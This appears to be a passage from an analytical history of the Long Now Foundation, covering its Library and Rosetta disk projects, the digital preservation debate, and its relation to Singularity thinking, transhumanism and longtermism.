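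Eno then argued that people have widened their sympathies before. They came to see slavery as intolerable, stopped sending children down mines and accepted that women should have a voice. He thought the next step was to treat great-grandchildren, and their great-grandchildren, as fellow humans with a claim on people living today. Art could help by letting people try out new feelings before they live by them, and he saw the Clock as a project of this kind.

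The comparison overlooks that enslaved people escaped, rebelled and testified, and that women campaigned for the vote. People who do not yet exist cannot do any of this, so changing minds on their behalf will probably be harder. Eno also does not discuss how much the living should give up for them, but he gives a reason to care about the distant future that does not depend on a monument.

*Civilizations with longer nows look after things better*, on the foundation's website, describes the book as building on this essay. That cannot be quite right, since the foundation's records from the early 2000s date the essay to May 2000. The book does contain an earlier version of the New York story, which presumably caused the confusion.

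### What the Library was for

The Library was the practical half of the case. Brand wanted it to do jobs that existing archives did badly, such as looking after scientific studies that run for centuries. Another job was keeping the Responsibility Record, a register of policy decisions with long-term consequences. In *A challenge to think in multimillennial terms*, Brand explained the register to The Christian Science Monitor using the dispute over logging the ancient redwoods of Headwaters forest in California. Each side would pay a fee to register its arguments, and later generations could compare them with what happened.

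This would address a weakness in long-term policy, because few people remember what anyone promised by the time the results are known. However, the people most open to blame would have the least reason to contribute, let alone pay.

Brand proposed stocking the library with history, archaeology, environmental books, great textbooks and science fiction, with the science fiction arranged by date so that readers could see how ideas of the future had changed. Times Higher Education's *The library* (1999), an extract from the book, also includes a proposal by the scientist James Lovelock for a "start-up manual for civilisation", beginning with how to make fire. Deveson complained that there would be little poetry or great literature, although people who tell children about Odysseus are already taking part in a 3,000-year-old tradition. The best reply is that many other libraries already preserve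 Homer's work.

### The digital dark age

Brand's most urgent argument for the Library was that computer files were being lost. In *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (Library Journal, February 1999), he claimed that the world had never lost so much information so irretrievably. Magnetic tapes and CD-ROMs lasted about ten years, and the machines and programs that could read them often disappeared sooner, so even a perfectly preserved file might be impossible to open. Storage was cheap, but preservation meant continually moving files to new equipment and keeping them readable. Businesses had no reason to pay for this once the data stopped earning money, so Brand thought libraries, universities and governments should do it.

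Overland's *The digital dark age* (2015) suggests that Brand may have been the first prominent person to raise the alarm, in 1998. Brand credited Hillis with the comparison to a dark age. Hillis expected engineers to design longer-lasting media once people got past the year 2000, but Brand thought they would do so only if librarians kept demanding it.

Brand listed Landsat satellite data from the 1960s among the losses, but NASA didn't launch the first Landsat until 1972. Rose told Smith a better story, in which NASA rebuilt a machine to read its old remote-sensing tapes and then found that nobody knew what the data meant.

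Brand was also too gloomy about the web, which he said had a memory of about two months. His source was Brewster Kahle, who had founded the Internet Archive in 1996 to save web pages. By March 2024 it held 866 billion of them on 20,000 hard drives, according to Momméja. Its staff replaced 2,453 drives in 2015, nearly seven a day. Brand was right that preservation takes constant work, but he underestimated how much one nonprofit could preserve.

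Kahle, Brand and Hillis discussed this at "Time and Bits", a meeting at the Getty Center in Los Angeles on 8–10 February 1998. Two Getty institutes organized it with the foundation, and an online forum ran from October 1997 to June 1998. (Smith dates the meeting to 1999, the year the Getty published the proceedings.) The participants did not agree on one solution, but the foundation took up a suggestion that Kahle brought to the meeting.

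### Pages on nickel

Kahle suggested giving up on computer formats and engraving readable pages in metal. A beam of ions etches tiny images of the pages onto a nickel disk about three inches across. The reader needs a microscope, but no particular computer or program. Kelly (2000), in *The Rosetta Disk*, credits the technology to Los Alamos and the company Norsam Technologies, although Smith names Lawrence Livermore, another government laboratory.

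A disk could hold up to 350,000 pages, but people would need an electron microscope to read text that small. The Rosetta Project, as the foundation called the work, chose larger text that people could read with an optical microscope at 1,000 times magnification, which cut the capacity to around 30,000 pages. If that many pages filled the disk, each would still be only about a third of a millimetre wide.

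Carlston suggested filling the disk with translations of the world's most translated texts. If it carried the same text in many languages, someone who could read one of them could use it to decipher the others, as scholars had done with the Rosetta Stone. The foundation chose the first three chapters of Genesis, which translators had already put into thousands of languages, and hired Jim Mason, a young artist who had studied languages and anthropology, to design the disk. Mason and his colleagues added local creation stories, a basic vocabulary, a guide to writing and pronunciation, and facts about each language. The design in 2000 allowed 27 pages for each of 1,000 languages. Around the edge, the text started at a size that people could read unaided and shrank until they needed a lens, which showed them that the rest required magnification.

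The Lazy Eight Foundation paid for the prototype, and only one copy existed in late 2000. In 2004 an early version with 6,000 pages left Earth on the European Space Agency's Rosetta probe, which came down on a comet in 2016. Long Now unveiled the finished disk, which holds 14,000 pages in 1,500 languages, in 2008.

The makers estimated that a disk would last between 2,000 and 10,000 years. Nobody can test this directly, and the lower figure is only a fifth of the Clock's intended life. Since nobody can add to a nickel disk, it is a poor substitute for a working library and makes more sense as a backup for a small body of knowledge chosen in advance.

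The foundation also began to think of the Library less as a building. In June 2000 it held a "10,000 Year Library" conference at Stanford's libraries, again funded by Lazy Eight. According to a Long Now Foundation project list, the main purpose was to start treating all libraries as parts of a single 10,000-year library. This was more practical than filling a vault in the desert, because most of the collection and staff already existed.

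### Lots of copies

The clearest sign that the founders' case persuaded someone is a 2020 blog post, *The Long Now*, in which the computer scientist David Rosenthal wrote that a talk by Brand and Hillis about 25 years earlier "was what started me thinking about long-term digital preservation". LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") followed a couple of years after the talk. The system lets libraries keep their own copies of electronic journals and repair them by comparing them with other libraries' copies.

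Rosenthal credits the talk with his interest in the problem but not with the design, and he was recalling it a quarter of a century later. Still, his account is better evidence of influence than anything Brand had for the photographs, because it comes from the person who did the work. The foundation later borrowed the principle. Kelly wanted to scatter tens of thousands of Rosetta disks around the world because most time capsules are soon forgotten and "sustaining care is the hard part".

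### The Wired circle and its critics

The group behind Brand's book was usually much more optimistic about speed than the book was. Brand described the founders as techno-optimists. Wired had published Hillis's Clock essay in a special issue on scenarios, which were also GBN's business. Scenario planners write several plausible stories about the future rather than trying to predict it, and a company then checks whether its plans would work in each.

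In 1997 Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden wrote *The Long Boom*, a very hopeful story for Wired. They imagined that new technology and open markets would bring 25 more years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. They also listed ten things that could spoil it, including terrorism, climate disruption and a plague. Several of these had happened by 2020, so the list has proved more accurate than the main story. Schwartz and Leyden defended their optimism by arguing that people without a hopeful vision become short-sighted and selfish. Brand's hopes for the Clock rested on much the same belief about how a vision of the future affects people. In 2001 he and Leyden wrote a piece for GBN called "Taking the Really Long View".

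Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, had attacked this outlook in their 1995 essay *The Californian Ideology*. They argued that West Coast technologists had combined hippie ideals with free-market economics and ignored both the poor and the public money behind their own industry. The point about public money fits the Rosetta disk rather well, since its technology came from a government laboratory. But Brand's book is a poor example of free-market thinking. He wrote that commerce "may instruct but must not control" the slower layers, and that unrestrained commerce easily turns into crime. He also thought governments had to back sewers, roads and other infrastructure because the returns come too slowly for ordinary investors.

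The historian Fred Turner made a subtler criticism in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He argued that Brand's great skill was bringing influential people together, and that his networks carried over from the 1960s a belief in changing society through tools and consciousness instead of politics. The Clock fits that description closely, since it is a tool for changing consciousness and the foundation's rule was to take no sides. The best reply is that such networks sometimes produce useful work outside politics, as in Rosenthal's case. That reply does not answer Turner's criticism on questions that people can settle only through politics, such as who should pay to protect a forest.

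Anderson enjoyed Brand's book more than James Gleick's *Faster*, which he reviewed alongside it, but he was unsure whether to take Brand's seriously. He thought the founders were unlikely custodians for ten millennia because so many came from the "wired world". He asked where the historians, archaeologists and literary scholars were. Brand had at least consulted the historian William McNeill about what to preserve. By August 1999, four months before Anderson's review, the board also included Michael Keller, head of Stanford's libraries, according to *In Nevada, clock may mark the passing of millenniums*.

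## Tracing the links to transhumanism and longtermism

The West Coast culture that Turner and other critics described also included transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. Some later writers also tie the foundation to longtermism, a moral view that got its name in 2017. Having written for the same magazines and had the same friends is weak evidence of such links. Documented contact is better evidence, though people can sit on a board together for years without changing each other's minds. To show influence, a historian needs a record of one person taking an idea from another, or work in which the borrowing is visible.

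### The Singularity

The founders borrowed the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that technology would probably produce greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years. Vinge thought this might happen through computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The new minds would then create still more intelligent ones, and humans would no longer be able to control or predict progress. He doubted that governments could stop it, since any country that held back would lose ground to its rivals, and he thought human extinction was possible. He wrote that he would rather watch all this from "one thousand years' remove" than from twenty.

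Vinge presented the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Whole Earth Review, the magazine Brand had founded, printed a slightly different version that winter, though this does not show that Brand chose it. Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, was already discussing similar questions. Vinge mentions a workshop it held in August 1992 on "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". Most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in 10 to 40 years.

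The founders' own writing provides the evidence of Vinge's influence. Hillis used the word "Singularity" in his 1995 essay, and Brand listed him among the people who had adopted it from Vinge in *The Singularity*, chapter 4 of Brand's book. But they used it more loosely than Vinge did. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches". Brand used the word for whatever happens if technology keeps accelerating. He treated superhuman machines as one possible cause, alongside self-replicating nanomachines, a merging of computing with biotechnology, and an internet that becomes conscious.

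Brand was also more interested in how the prospect of the Singularity changes people's behavior than in whether it would happen. Some enthusiasts expected it in about 2035. If everything after that is unknowable, planning for it seems pointless and haste looks like a virtue. He called the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity" and assumed that people would somehow avoid it, partly by warning about it early and starting to "build in correctives". He did not name any correctives in the chapter, but a clock that counts every year the same is an obvious candidate.

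Brand therefore took the idea from the same writer as many transhumanists but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He still held this view after the founding years. In *Bruce Sterling*, Brand (2004) wrote that accelerating technology makes long-term thinking seem "either impossible or irrelevant", and he named extropians and "trans-humanists" among those who had enthusiastically embraced the Singularity.

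The foundation also gave the enthusiasts a hearing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines, gave a Long Now talk, which Brand summarized in *Escape velocity*. Kurzweil said that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000. The figures only work if he meant 10,000 years at today's rate, because if the rate had always doubled every decade, the next ten years alone would match everything that came before. Either way, he expected the changes of the future half of the long now to happen in less than a century.

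### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Brand had close contact with the nanotechnology movement, beginning long before the Clock. The movement's leading theorist, Eric Drexler, proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Brand began following Drexler's ideas in 1975, when Drexler was an undergraduate working on space settlements. Brand described their connection in a foreword to *Unbounding the Future*, a book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit that the Bootstrap Institute dates to 1991.

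Drexler and Peterson started the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote the benefits of such technologies and prevent their misuse. Brand wrote to ask for its literature and soon joined its board of advisers. He then urged the couple to bring together researchers who did not know of each other's work, and Foresight held its first nanotechnology conference at Stanford in 1989. SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute* lists Brand and Kurzweil as advisers in July 2013.

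Some of the influence clearly went from Brand to Foresight, since he pressed for the conference. Drexler's influence on the Clock is harder to show. In the foreword, Brand recalled that his environmentalist friends had used "technofix" as a dirty word until they noticed that some technologies changed people's perspective for the better. His examples included satellites, whose pictures of the Earth had helped the ecology movement, and he thought nanotechnology might shift people's perspective too. By 1998 he was using the same pictures to argue for the Clock. The argument was Brand's own, and he had applied it to nanotechnology first.

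Foresight may have had more effect on Brand's chapter about the Singularity. He had praised Drexler for seeing that dangerous technologies needed "serious anticipatory debate", and Brand's later advice to warn people early is much the same idea. He did not credit Drexler with it in the chapter, so the influence is plausible but undocumented. The Clock, designed to be maintainable with Bronze Age technology, shows no obvious influence from molecular engineering.

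### Bill Joy's dinner with Hillis

Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who helped pay for the Nevada land, moved in the same circles and became much more frightened. In his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Joy had raised the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, very likely the one Brand had urged Foresight to hold, but then lost interest because physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon.

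Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine might copy itself. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. An accident could be just as bad. In the "gray goo" scenario, tiny replicators spread faster than anyone can stop them and destroy the living world.

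While forming these views, Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis, whose knowledge of computing and physics he respected more than anyone else's. Joy showed him some disturbing passages, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that robots would displace humans. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

Joy was surprised, though he had read Hillis's comment in Kurzweil's book that "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it". That is a transhumanist wish by any ordinary definition. It is hard to reconcile with the alarm in Brand's chapter, so the founders did not share a single view of where technology was heading. But Joy wrote that Hillis's reply was aimed at Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with robots, and he did not record what Hillis thought about engineered plagues or gray goo.

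The foundation bought the land in 1999, late enough that Joy's fears could have led him to back the Clock. But when he introduced Hillis in the essay, he described the Clock only as a way to draw attention to society's "pitifully short attention span". His gift shows that a man worried about extinction liked the project, but it doesn't show why.

### What the extropians made of the Clock

The extropians were a transhumanist group whose email list discussed the Singularity, nanotechnology and life extension. In a post of 2 January titled *Clock of the Long Now*, the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), a member, quoted a Wall Street Journal item about an 80-foot clock that would cost $10 million. As a "Singularitarian", a supporter of the Singularity, he was "fundamentally opposed" to the Clock on philosophical grounds. But he also found it "highly encouraging", because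 it looked to him like the sort of inscrutable object that an ancient race leaves behind when it vanishes, and so perhaps humanity was preparing to vanish too.

Yudkowsky's second post about the Clock, on 23 March, was longer and more serious. It opens with a fable in which alien philosophers argue over a great clock whose builders disappeared a few years after finishing it. He expected human history to end within 20 years and nominated himself for "Arch-Nemesis of the Long Now". Yet he thought people should build the Clock and was proud to belong to a species that could.

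He now put the clock's cost at $40 million, four times the figure he had quoted in January, and gave no source. He asked why rich people would pay for a clock that encouraged everyone to slow down while Foresight struggled to support itself. He also wanted similar funding for the Singularity Institute, which hoped to create an intelligence greater than any human's. He raised the possibility that some of the money should go toward "preventing the destruction of the world", but rejected that argument because he thought humanity could easily afford both. He could not understand why people cared about one and not the other. He does not seem to have known that Brand had been an adviser to Foresight and probably still was in 2000.

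Discussion on the list returned to the subject in January 2001, when the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick asked what an approaching Singularity would mean for the Clock. A member signing as ct (2001) found the question puzzling and wondered whether the Clock might be humanity's tombstone. Apparently joking, ct also asked whether to keep paying the monthly bills or take out a policy with Alcor, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky (2001) reposted his fable the next day, this time signing as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute.

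These messages show that some transhumanists knew about the Clock and liked it as an object but thought its purpose conflicted with theirs. None of the messages came from a founder, and nothing in them suggests that either the list or the foundation influenced the other.

### A bet on machine intelligence

In 2002 the foundation brought the two outlooks together through Long Bets, its new scheme for wagers that take years to settle. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, one of the foundation's founding directors, agreed to make the first bet. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) set out the terms. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that human judges could not reliably tell it from a person in conversation, and Kapor bet against him. The proceeds would go to charity.

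The bet still appears to be open in 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus lists it as a question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), due to resolve on 1 January 2030. Its 525 forecasters give Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. In 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa challenged Elon Musk to a $500,000 bet on artificial general intelligence, and Kevin Kelly offered to host it beside the older one (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). The Kurzweil bet documents contact between Long Now and a leading proponent of the Singularity, but Kapor was betting against him.

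### How longtermism differs

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) later defined it as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. "Strong longtermism" holds that it is the single most important. The founders of Long Now would probably have accepted the weaker version, but they thought about the future quite differently.

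Longtermism looks much further ahead than the Clock does. MacAskill cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation is about the coming "millions, billions, and trillions of years". The Clock's full 10,000 years would cover only 1 percent of the first million.

Longtermists also have a more exact moral argument. MacAskill asks readers to imagine moving everyone in a population to different times while keeping their lives just as good. He thinks the result would be equally valuable, so when people live does not affect how much they matter. This rules out the usual practice in economics of giving future welfare less weight for each year of delay. At the typical rate he mentions, 1.5 percent a year, the weight after *t* years is:

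1 ÷ 1.015^*t*

At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, a life 500 years from now would count for about 1/1,700 of a life today, and a life 10,000 years from now for about 2 × 10^-65, which is effectively zero. Someone who accepted that rate would have no reason to do anything for the people of the year 12000, so Long Now and longtermism at least both reject it.

In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022), Karpf summarized the longtermist argument that there could be trillions of future people, whose interests would far outweigh those of people alive now. Eno and Brand made no such calculation. MacAskill comes close to Eno's argument about widening sympathy when he calls future people "disenfranchised", though the resemblance does not show that he took it from Eno.

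Hillis came closer to the longtermist calculation in a 2011 interview that Karpf quotes. Asked how he could justify working on the Clock when he had also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research, he replied that the Clock was more important: "Over the long run, I think this will make more difference to more people." He was comparing causes as a longtermist would, six years before the word existed. Karpf, who has lost friends and relatives to cancer, found the answer infuriating. Hillis's argument also depends on the Clock changing how people behave, and he had little evidence that it would.

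Extinction is central to longtermism but was marginal to the Clock. According to Muñoz-Sueiro's *Longtermism*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10 from artificial general intelligence, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. (An existential catastrophe would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) Brand's chapter shows that the founders knew about such dangers, but they designed the Clock to change people's attention, not to lower any particular risk. The foundation calls the 10,000-year span "an implicit statement of optimism" because it implies that civilization is only halfway through its history. Longtermists see that long future as what most needs protection.

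The two also differ over speed. Karpf calls both groups "accelerationists", who think faster technological change is good on balance. Some people around Long Now held that view, and *The Long Boom*, written by some of them, reflects it, but Brand's warning about the Singularity does not. Longtermism has no fixed position. MacAskill intended the term to be compatible with any factual view about what works, and he notes that the economist Tyler Cowen sees faster economic and technological progress as one of the best ways to improve the long-run future.

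### The search for a debt

MacAskill does not mention Long Now in his account of how he named longtermism. He says Ord and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began discussing possible terms because Ord was writing a book on existential risk. He also thanks the philosopher Hilary Greaves and cites Beckstead as having stated a similar view earlier.

*Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that MacAskill's 2022 book acknowledges the foundation as an example of long-term thinking. This shows that he knew of the foundation, but not that he learned from it. The post traces the underlying ideas to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, published in 1984, 12 years before Long Now was founded, and to Nick Bostrom's first paper on existential risk, published in 2002.

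MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom are not known to have acknowledged any debt to Long Now in their writings. One of them may have done so somewhere less prominent, but even critics who would gladly connect Long Now with longtermism have not produced an example. Karpf, who has written against both, sees only a "familial resemblance" between the West Coast technology project and the Oxford school of moral philosophy.

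Kemper (2024), in *Deep Time and Microtime*, draws a stronger connection through funding. He groups the Clock with other Silicon Valley-backed projects, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the FTX Future Fund, and argues that they all promote longtermism. He names Musk, Bezos, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried as donors to one or more of them. But Bezos could be on that list for his gift to the Clock alone, so the list does not show that the same people funded both the Clock and the other projects. Kemper traces longtermism itself to Bostrom, whom he calls a transhumanist philosopher. On that account, transhumanism influenced longtermism independently of Long Now.

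Bastian (2024), in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, calls the Clock "chronowashing", by analogy with corporate greenwashing. Bezos pays for a monument to patience, while Amazon trains its customers to expect everything immediately and employs warehouse workers on short, insecure contracts. She thinks the foundation loses credibility if it does not speak out about this. This is a serious criticism of the Texas project, but it reveals little about what the founders originally believed, because Bezos was not a backer in the 1990s.

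Muñoz-Sueiro then used Bastian's argument, which was about long-term thinking in general, against longtermism. Muñoz-Sueiro first came across "longtermism" at a gathering of basket weavers in Spain, where a member of Long Now spoke about the Clock, a library for future readers, a plan to bring back the woolly mammoth and a party in 2269 for which he already had a ticket. None of these projects depends on counting future lives or ranking the risks of extinction.
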